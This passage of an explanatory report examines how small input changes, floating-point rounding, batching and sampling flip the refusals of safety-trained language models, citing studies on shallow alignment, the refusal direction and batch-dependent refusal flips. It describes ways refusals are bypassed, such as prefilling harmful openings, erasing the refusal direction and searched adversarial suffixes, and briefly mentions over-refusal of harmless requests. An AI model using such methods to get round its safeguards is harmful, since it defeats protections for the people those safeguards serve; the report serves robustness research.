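# How small input changes and floating-point noise affect the refusals of safety-trained language models

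## How a model comes to refuse, and when a refusal is easy to overturn

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to comply with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for instructions on breaking into a house. A model sometimes switches from refusing a request to complying with it, or the reverse, after a change that doesn't affect the request's meaning, such as an extra space in the prompt or a different order in which the chip adds numbers. This report calls such a switch a flip.

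How often ordinary noise flips a refusal is a separate question from how easily someone who searches for a prompt whose refusal flips can find one, and the answers can differ widely. A model that answers consistently is also not necessarily safe, since it can give the same harmful reply every time.

### Tokens, logits and decoding

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token i with logit z<sub>i</sub> has probability exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) divided by the sum of exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T) over every token j in the vocabulary, where T is a setting called the temperature. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next.

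Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the highest-scoring token. At any higher temperature, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and raising the temperature makes those probabilities more even. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 5 and 3. Greedy decoding always picks the first, while sampling picks it about 88% of the time at temperature 1 and about 73% of the time at temperature 2.

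### Safety training

Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This base model has no particular tendency to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training moves the first model toward replies that the second model scores highly.

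Direct preference optimization does without the second model. For a harmful prompt x it takes a refusal r and a harmful reply h, and it minimizes a loss that Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write as

−log σ( β [ log p(r|x)/p<sub>base</sub>(r|x) − log p(h|x)/p<sub>base</sub>(h|x) ] ).

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p<sub>base</sub> is the probability under the base model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls as the model favors the refusal over the harmful reply more strongly than the base model does.

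Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) pointed out in *Jailbroken* that safety training competes with the training to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions. They also argued that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model can understand requests it never learned to refuse.

### One request, from prompt to refusal

Suppose someone sends the burglary request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. The software wraps the request in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The tokens pass through the model's layers. Each token position has a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to these numbers, partly by using information from earlier positions.

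The model combines its information about the request at the last markers of the template. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless text much more clearly from the activations at the markers that open the assistant's turn than from those at the words of the reply. The network computes the logits for the first token of the reply from the activations at the final marker. For this request, "I" has the highest logit, then "cannot" does at the next step, and the model continues the refusal for 325 tokens.

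### Why the opening tokens matter

Such openings are very regular. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock phrases. The base model, which has had no safety training, produced harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the experimenters started its reply with a few apologetic words, that rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

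Safety training could therefore succeed by changing little more than those first words, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it does. They compared the next-token probabilities of chat and base models at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterward. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

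Part of the explanation is that people seldom write training examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then stops. In training from feedback, the model learns from its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

Lyu and colleagues point to another cause in the mathematics of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit equals 1 minus that token's current probability. If the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the gradient is 0.01; at a probability of 0.1, it is 0.9. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can easily predict the rest, so most of the learning happens at the opening. Their theorem assumes near-certainty at later positions, but the probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, which they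 present as support for a weaker version of the claim. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on. They also attribute the decline to training signals that weaken with position.

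Later work qualifies this picture but does not overturn it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), which mostly studied small models, found that refusal depends on an early stretch of the reply rather than on any single token, and that the model still registers the request as harmful while it complies. Lyu and colleagues showed that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal can make the rest of the reply harmful, so a longer safe opening does not guarantee a safe reply. The training method also affects how far into the reply the effect extends. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppresses unsafe tokens far beyond the opening.

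### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their first token is seldom the start of a refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate the likelihood of refusal from the activations at each token. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the estimate rose during the reasoning, held steady, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When the researchers switched off a small set of components that worked against refusal, the share of harmful replies from poorly aligned models fell below 10%, which is fair evidence that the drop helps cause these models to comply with harmful requests.

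Training can also place the decision to refuse after the first output token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a request before it answers. The effect of safety training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that gives the decision, and fades afterward. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their difference from the base model stays high through both the reasoning and the answer. For such models, a measurement at the first output token may miss the decision.

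### The refusal direction

The decision to refuse can also be detected in the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and at each template token after the instruction, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

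They tested it in two ways. First, they erased the direction by replacing each activation x with x − r(r·x), where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. This removes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest. Models that normally refused almost all of 100 harmful instructions then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Second, they added the direction to the activations at one layer, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Both effects appeared in all 13 open chat models they tried, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

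Arditi and colleagues call the result an existence proof. They leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like "harm" or "danger", and later work gives evidence for several refusal directions. Even so, the strength of an activation along this one direction is a useful measure of how strongly a prompt triggers refusal.

### The margin and the distance to the boundary

The margin puts the decision into a single number:

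s(x) = (score for refusing) − (score for complying).

Under greedy decoding, a positive margin s(x) corresponds to refusal and a negative one to compliance. The boundary is the set of inputs where s(x) = 0, and a near-boundary prompt has a margin close to zero.

Researchers compute the two scores in different ways. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a model's refusals and convert the sum, P, to log(P/(1 − P)). A value of 2 corresponds to a P of about 0.88. This method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate a reply, but it is rough. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cautions that the token "I" is not specific to refusals. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), one stock opening began about 88% of the refusals in a labeled set, but its probability predicted refusal only moderately well, scoring 0.764 on a scale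 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Other versions of the margin use more of the reply. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) compare the average logits of refusal words and compliance words at every step, with the sign reversed so that a positive value favors compliance. Over the first five tokens, their measure distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with a score of 0.771 on the same scale. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares the log-likelihoods of a whole refusal and a whole helpful reply. Margins under different definitions are not directly comparable, and Park and colleagues warn that even their own raw values cannot be compared across models.

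How much change a refusal can withstand depends on the margin and also on how fast the margin moves when the input does. The gradient, ∇s(x), measures that speed. Here x stands for the numbers by which the network represents the prompt's tokens, and for a small change δ

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x)·δ.

The shortest change that brings a refusal's margin to zero points straight against the gradient, and its length is

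d ≈ s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖,

where ‖∇s(x)‖ is the size of the gradient. For a prompt on the compliance side, the absolute value of s(x) takes the place of s(x). The formula comes from research on image classifiers: Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used it to find the smallest alteration that changes a picture's label, and *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives it for the difference between two class scores, which is the form needed here.

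A hypothetical prompt with a margin of 2 and a gradient of size 40 is 2/40 = 0.05 from the decision boundary. If its gradient were 4, the distance would be 0.5. A second prompt with a margin of only 1 and a gradient of 5 is 0.2 from the boundary, four times as far as the first. A smaller margin therefore means a decision is easier to flip only when the prompts being compared have gradients of similar size.

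The formula is a local approximation that is exact where the margin changes at a constant rate. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so DeepFool takes a step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Text has a further complication that pictures largely lack, because swapping one token for another is a jump between fixed points. A point on the boundary 0.05 away may therefore not correspond to any prompt that someone could type.

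Harmless requests can also lie near the boundary. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied prompts in many languages and found that the harmless prompts that models refused lay closer to a classifier's threshold than those they answered helpfully.

### Four sources of change

An edit to the text changes x, and the margin changes with it. The other three sources leave the prompt as it is.

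Rounding error is the difference between an exact result and the nearest number the chip can store. It can vary from run to run, for instance when a server processes the same prompt in a different batch (a group of requests handled together). A shift of 0.01 in the margin may flip the model's decision on a prompt with a margin of 0.005, but not on one with a margin of 2.

Quantization stores a model's weights or intermediate values with fewer bits, which replaces s with a slightly different function. A prompt that flips for this reason tends to stay flipped on every run of the quantized model.

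Random sampling does not change the margin at the start of the reply, but it lets the program pick a token other than the top one. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the effect in seven open models. At temperature 2.0, a high setting, 91.9% of the refusals given under greedy decoding remained refusals on average. In ten tries, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding drew at least one coherent non-refusal, depending on the model.

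Results are hard to interpret when an experiment does not separate these sources. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. The labels included "partial" as well as "refuse" and "comply", so not every change was a flip in the sense used here. Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, about 5% to 12% changed. Larsen attributes this to rounding on the chip and to inconsistency in the model that assigned the labels. Greedy decoding removes only the variation due to sampling. It also does not change which side of the boundary a prompt lies on, so the model will repeatedly comply with a harmful request that has a margin of −3.

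### Accidents and searches

The distance d is the length of the shortest path across the boundary, and an accidental change is unlikely to follow that path. In a space of n dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the gradient. For an input of 4,096 numbers that is 1/64, so the invented prompt at a distance of 0.05 would typically need a random change of length 3.2, if the approximation held that far. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concluded that the boundary in image classifiers is further away in most directions and close in a few. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) gives a theoretical account of such directions for refusals.

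Arditi and colleagues tested a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B, on 128 harmful instructions. They ran the instructions as written, then with a random string of characters at the end, and then with a string of the same length found by a search for one that prevents refusal. With the random string, the model's activations still pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With the searched-for string, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests. The comparison covers one model and one searched-for string, but it shows how a refusal can survive random additions and still fail against a chosen one.

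## How rounding errors arise and when they grow

A chip stores each value in a fixed number of bits, so it rounds most of the results it computes. A language model does billions of these calculations for every token, and each layer starts from the rounded output of the layer before. The errors are usually too small to change which token has the highest logit, but they can change it when the top two tokens are almost tied.

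### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. A sign bit makes the number positive or negative, the exponent sets its scale, and the fraction supplies its digits:

value = (−1)<sup>sign</sup> × 2<sup>exponent</sup> × (1 + fraction).

The number 20 is 2<sup>4</sup> × 1.25, so its exponent is 4 and its fraction is 0.25. An exponent of 4 covers the numbers from 16 up to 32, and the fraction divides this range into equal steps. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, has 7 bits for the fraction, which gives 128 steps, each 0.125 wide. The steps are twice as wide from 32 to 64 and half as wide from 8 to 16.

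| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Step between 1 and 2 | Step between 16 and 32 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 | about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0156 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 | about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

BF16 and FP16 take half the memory of FP32. BF16 has the same range as FP32 but less precision. FP16 has steps eight times finer than BF16's but a much smaller range.

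Suppose a model's exact logits for two tokens are 20.08 and 20.15. The nearest BF16 number to both is 20.125, so the stored logits are tied. The software then breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which may be the one with the lower exact logit. FP16 would store the logits as about 20.078 and 20.156, preserving their order. Rounding can also widen a difference. In BF16, 20.18 becomes 20.125 and 20.19 becomes 20.25, so an earlier error of 0.01 can turn into one of 0.125.

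*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) gives the standard formula for the error of a single operation:

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε.

Here ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(a ∘ b) is the result the chip stores. The limit ε is about 0.0039 for BF16, 0.00049 for FP16 and 0.00000006 for FP32. Because ε limits the error relative to the size of the exact result, the error can be larger when the result is larger.

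### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but the two can differ when the chip rounds after every step. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a = 0.0027, b = 0.0016 and c = 1. In BF16, where the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, (a + b) + c rounds to 1.0078125 and a + (b + c) rounds to 1.

- (a + b) + c: the small numbers add up to 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. This is just past the midpoint between 1 and 1.0078125, so it rounds up to 1.0078125.
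- a + (b + c): 0.0016 + 1 is 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Rounding removes the small numbers if the chip adds each one to the 1 separately, but not if it adds them together first. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders here, but order does affect some FP32 sums. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, for example, it changes the last bit of the result.

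Longer sums can be added in more orders, so they can produce more results. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. He got 102 different totals, all within 10<sup>−16</sup> of zero.

### Why one server gives one prompt different numbers

Most of a language model's computation consists of long sums. Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and a graphics chip (GPU) divides this work among many cores. When a server processes a large batch of requests, there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their subtotals. For example, it might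 split a sum of 100 numbers into five parts of 20 numbers each.

Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. How the sum is split can depend on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times, even though other users' text doesn't enter the calculation.

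Another common explanation is that cores add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order of addition varies with their timing. Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation, arguing that no step in an ordinary run of a language model needs such additions because programmers have replaced them with sums in a fixed order. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results. But in the same kind of calculation, the result for the first row differed depending on whether the GPU processed that row alone or with 2,047 others.

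The lab then tested a whole server. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and received 80 different replies. When it switched to batch-invariant code, which a later section describes, all 1,000 replies were identical. Since the new code fixed the order of addition and left the rest of the model alone, this is good evidence that batch size caused the variation on that server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, accepted the explanation and built on the lab's code. The lab's argument doesn't cover sums that several chips compute jointly, or training, where one common operation often does add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

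A controlled test on a much smaller model supports the same conclusion. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 on fixed passages of text and recorded its top token at 32,640 positions. Rerunning each passage alone changed nothing, but running it in a batch of 32 changed the top token at 62 positions (0.19%).

They also found that the effect depends on the length of the text. With passages of 384 tokens in BF16, batches of 8 and 16 altered the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, but a batch of 32 altered none. With passages of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried changed the gap. The software evidently used the same order of addition in the cases where nothing changed. Someone who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model's results are always repeatable.

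### How close a tie has to be

Rounding errors change the top token only if they favor a rival by more than the rival's deficit. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write the condition as

Δz(v) − Δz(top) > z(top) − z(v),

where z is a token's logit in one run, Δz is the amount by which it differs in the other run, and v is the rival token. An error that raises both logits equally has no effect. The right-hand side, for the second-placed token, is the gap between the top two logits. It resembles the margin but is not the same, since the top two tokens are often two ways of continuing the same refusal or the same helpful answer.

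Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 math problems in BF16 and again in FP16. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical replies, but 59 of the 100 replies differed between formats. In 30 of these, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the point where the replies diverged, as in the example of 20.08 and 20.15. The average gap there was 0.039, compared with 5.7 at comparison points in the replies that matched.

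Rounding errors built up through the model's 22 layers by about the same amount whether or not the replies differed. The final matrix multiplication, which turns activations into logits, made the total error about five times larger, so a typical logit was off by about 0.026. An error of that size can easily reverse a gap of 0.01 between two logits but has almost no chance of reversing a gap of 5.

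Changes in batch size follow the same pattern. In an FP16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 changed tokens came from positions where the gap was below 0.05, and only 4.3% of positions had a gap that small. In their second test, which compared the three formats on one chip, batching changed the top token at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

They describe the errors as scaling exactly with the format, which is true of the smallest change that can occur. It was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32, as expected from the number of fraction bits. But by their figures, the typical change was only about 870 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. In the 16-bit formats, about half of the batching errors are smaller than half a step and round away, while FP32 has steps fine enough to preserve most of them.

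Near-ties also matter under random sampling. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on four kinds of chip, 50 times per setting, and measured how much each token's probability varied. The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

Under the softmax function, a small change in logits affects probabilities most when two tokens are about equally likely. With two tokens, a small shift in the difference between their logits changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. A shift of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, and a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. At temperatures above 0, where tokens are drawn at random, rounding therefore slightly changes the odds of each draw.

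### Accuracy and length across machines

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such errors can change a model's results on standard tests. They ran four models under greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They report that this model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and its response length differed by 9,000 tokens.

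In BF16, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. The differences between the best and worst settings were larger than these figures. In FP16 the standard deviations fell to 5.74 points and 5,990 tokens, and in FP32 both were zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, varied much less in BF16, with standard deviations of 1.71 points and 211 tokens.

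The standard deviation of 9.15 points in AIME accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16. Yet more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between settings, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The overall score hardly moved because answers that went from right to wrong roughly balanced those that went the other way, so a stable average is poor evidence that individual replies are stable.

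Researchers disagree on whether larger batches make the noise worse. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches. Fu and colleagues saw the noise grow with batch size on all their chips. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical error changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. The three groups used different models, numbers of chips and measures, any of which could explain the conflict. Until someone tests these factors together, there is no good reason to expect a particular batch size to produce less noise in general.

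### How a tiny change grows inside the model

The errors in the logits begin earlier in the network. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how a very small change to the input grows or dies out as it passes through the network. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in FP32. They slightly altered x, the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, rather than the prompt's text. They then recorded f(x), the final activations from which the model computes its logits.

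Their measure is the directional condition number, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the input moves in a chosen direction v of length 1:

κ(x, v) = ‖J(x)v‖ ≈ ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

The Jacobian J(x) is a table of the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. It extends the previous section's gradient from one output to many. If κ is 600, a step of 0.001 along v should move the output by about 0.6.

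In exact arithmetic, κ depends heavily on direction. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a singular value decomposition ranks 4,096 directions by their effect, with values from 615.3 down to nearly zero. Islam and colleagues compared these values with the model's behavior at different step sizes and distinguished three regimes.

The smallest changes to an input are lost to rounding, so the output stays constant to the last bit. In FP32, values near 0.01 are about 10<sup>−9</sup> apart, so adding 10<sup>−10</sup> to one leaves it unchanged.

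In the **chaotic** regime, a slightly larger step is not lost in the first rounding and causes different rounding errors in later layers. At a step size of 10<sup>−10</sup>, strong, weak and random directions all showed similar growth, because the new rounding errors outweighed the effect of the step. Measured condition numbers could exceed a million.

With a step of 0.1, the results were **signal-dominated**, meaning that the change itself affected the output more than rounding errors did. The strong directions again moved the output more than the weak ones.

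When the measurements were repeated, the boundaries between regimes moved to larger steps in BF16 and to smaller steps in FP64, a 64-bit format, but the general pattern stayed the same.

Multiplying a step of 10<sup>−10</sup> by a condition number of a million gives a change of only 0.0001. For 100 prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, Islam and colleagues report a maximum drift in Llama's final activations of about that size. The average gap between the top two logits was 0.6175, and the minimum gap along the way was the same to four decimal places. In these tests, the changes grew enormously in relative terms but remained far too small to change the top token.

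The researchers measured the limit of the constant regime by searching for the largest step that left the final activations completely unchanged. The limit averaged 9 × 10<sup>−11</sup> across all 4,096 ranked directions and was similar for the strongest and the weakest. They also tried 1,000 angles within the plane of the two strongest directions. The limit there ranged from 1.8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 7.0 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, which is about a fourfold difference, although they describe it as "four orders of magnitude".

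They then adjusted the internal representation of the prompt about the capital of France until the top two logits were almost equal. They laid out a grid around that point with steps of 10<sup>−10</sup> and recorded which token had the highest logit at each grid point. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighboring pairs had different top tokens, depending on the plane. A straight boundary across a grid of that size would separate at most about 0.5% of pairs. The map had roughly 800 scattered patches instead of two clean regions.

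The result shows that the previous section's description of the decision boundary fails at very small scales. A boundary may look smooth from a distance, but within about 10<sup>−8</sup> of this one, which continuation won was close to unpredictable. The 16% comes from counting differences between neighboring points near a tie that the researchers constructed, so it is not the share of prompts whose answer would change. The researchers did not measure refusals either. They used harmful prompts only to measure numerical stability, and the near-tie was between two continuations of a sentence about France.

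Rounding also makes it hard to measure how sensitive a model really is. Anyone who estimates κ by taking a small step and dividing by its length partly measures rounding error. Islam and colleagues reduce this by averaging over many slightly shifted inputs:

κ<sub>smooth</sub> = ‖ (1/n) Σ f(x + εv + u<sub>j</sub>) − (1/n) Σ f(x + u<sub>j</sub>) ‖ / ε,

where each u<sub>j</sub> is a random shift of about 10<sup>−9</sup> along v, and n is the number of shifts. Each shift produces different rounding errors, which largely cancel in the average, while the effect of the step stays. For the strongest direction, with a true value of 615, a single measurement gave more than 900. Ten shifts brought the estimate down to about 600, and it stayed there with up to 4,000.

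Noise averaging could help researchers estimate a prompt's distance from the refusal boundary, which depends on the gradient. It requires two runs of the model for every shift, and it improves the measurement but does not make the model's replies more repeatable.

### From one changed token to a different reply

Once the top token changes, the difference between two runs is no longer tiny. They then continue different texts, and even perfect arithmetic from that point on would not remove the difference.

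In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103 they split, with 992 saying Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City". Both are correct. By the end, there were 80 different versions of the reply. In Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 and FP16, 24 of the 59 replies that differed also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens with a limit of 256.

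Noise is more likely to change at least one token in a longer reply. If each token has a probability q of changing, the chance of at least one change in n tokens is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. At the 0.19% rate that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, this chance is about 17% for 100 tokens and 85% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to change, which is not true of real text, but it helps explain why reasoning models, which write longer replies, varied so much more in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

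A change in the wording of a model's output doesn't always change the outcome. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write solutions to programming problems in BF16 and FP16. The text was identical for only 26.2% of problems, but the programs passed or failed alike on 97.6%. The model was less consistent on math, where it solved 9 of 100 problems only in BF16 and another 10 only in FP16, although its total scores differed by one point.

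Whether noise changes a model's decision to refuse depends on where a near-tie occurs, as well as on whether one occurs. If a model answers at once, its opening tokens largely settle whether it refuses, so noise has few chances to change the outcome. A model that reasons first may write thousands of tokens before it decides, and a change to any of them can alter the text the decision depends on.

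## Refusals that change although the prompt does not

Running the same prompt in a different batch sometimes changes whether a model refuses it. Estimates of how often this happens at temperature 0 range from about 0.16% to 12%, largely because researchers counted different things. Some of the changes they counted were scoring errors, and the model's decision stayed the same.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of batching, called A to D. All four used temperature 0 and compared the label on a prompt's reply under one serving condition with the label under another.

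### Study A: three small models

Study A produced 31,410 scored replies from Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In its main test, the widely used program vLLM ran each prompt alone and then in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The safety prompts included plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and science served as a control. If batching changed those answers as often as it changed replies to the safety prompts, its effect would be general noise rather than a particular problem for safety.

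The safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons and the capability label in 0.14%. Each comparison is between a prompt run at one batch size and the same prompt run alone, so a prompt can count up to five times.

Requests that arrive together don't always end up in the same batch, so Kadadekar also sent prompts as a list in a single call, which forces them into one batch. This changed 0.80% of safety labels, and the results agreed with the first method's 99.4% of the time.

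A smaller rerun used 187 prompts per model, chosen because their labels had changed before or their scores were close to the boundary. The rates rose to 1.68% for safety and 0.42% for capability. An increase would be expected if batching mainly affects prompts near the boundary, but the higher rates are weak evidence about ordinary prompts.

### How many of the changes were real

The scoring program looked for stock phrases such as "I can't". *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), the full report on Study A, reports that the program missed "can't" when it was written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Fixing this bug cut the number of changed cases from 49 to 44, of which 26 moved in the less safe direction and 18 in the safer one.

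The safety category also covered more than refusal. It included test questions about social stereotypes and common misconceptions, where a changed label means a change in how biased or truthful the answer is. According to the report's breakdown, these questions made up 32 of the 44 cases. The other 12, all jailbreaks, involved refusal. Eight changed from refusal to compliance and four from compliance to refusal.

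A later manual review of 63 candidate cases found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. *Conclusive Report 138-143*, which covers the wider research program, gives examples of both real and false changes. In one real change, Llama-3.2-3B refused to explain lock picking when it processed the prompt alone, but began to explain it when the prompt was in a batch of eight. In a typical false change, the model refuses both times, but its second reply lacks the phrases the software uses to detect refusals.

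One of the report's examples of a false flip is debatable. The second reply describes making explosives as dangerous and illegal but then starts explaining the chemistry, so another reviewer might count it as compliance. Only one person reviewed the 63 cases, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would agree.

The review implies a corrected rate of about 0.16%:

0.6% × 17/63 ≈ 0.16%.

The figure of 0.16% is a rough estimate that could be wrong in either direction. It is based on a rounded automated rate of 0.6%, and starting from 0.51% would give 0.14%. The review also covered only cases where the program had reported a change. If a reply opened with a refusal phrase and then complied, the program could have labeled it a refusal under both conditions, and the reviewer would not have seen it.

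### Study B: fifteen models

Study A suggested that batching affects safety more than capability, but Study B did not confirm this. Across 15 models of up to about 4 billion parameters, safety labels changed in 0.75% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.80%. The rate of safety label changes ranged from 0% for TinyLlama-1.1B to 2.39% for Phi-2. Grouping the models by type of safety training explained almost none of the variation (p = 0.942), although with only 15 models the study could have missed a moderate difference.

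The best predictor was output instability, the share of replies whose text changes at all when the batch size changes. Its correlation with the safety rate was 0.909 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.97). The correlation for a model's normal refusal rate was only 0.028.

If the scorer is consistent, a label can change only when the text does, which accounts for some of the 0.909. The measure is still useful as a first check because comparing two texts takes little compute and requires no judgment about their content.

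Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), the full report on Study B, reports that about 12% of replies from the first seven models tested changed in some way, but only about one in 24 of those changed replies received a different safety label. For Phi-3.5-mini, the text changed in 25% of cases and the safety label in 1.11%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 6.1% and 0.47%. A batch of 2 altered about as many replies as a batch of 32.

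A model can have a low rate of label changes because it rarely refuses, even if its refusals are not robust. SmolLM2-1.7B changed its safety label in only 0.38% of comparisons, but it refused just 25 times in the whole run, compared with 1,356 times for Qwen2.5-1.5B. TinyLlama's rate of zero may have the same explanation.

Larger models may be steadier. In a separate test within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell from 0.98% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.68%, 0.47% and finally 0.30% at 14.8 billion. The test used only one model of each size, and the lab lost the raw replies from the two largest when its computing session disconnected, so nobody can rescore them. Study B also relied on phrase matching without manual review. If its scorer made as many mistakes as Study A's, the true rates would be much lower than the published ones.

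### Study C: who else is in the batch

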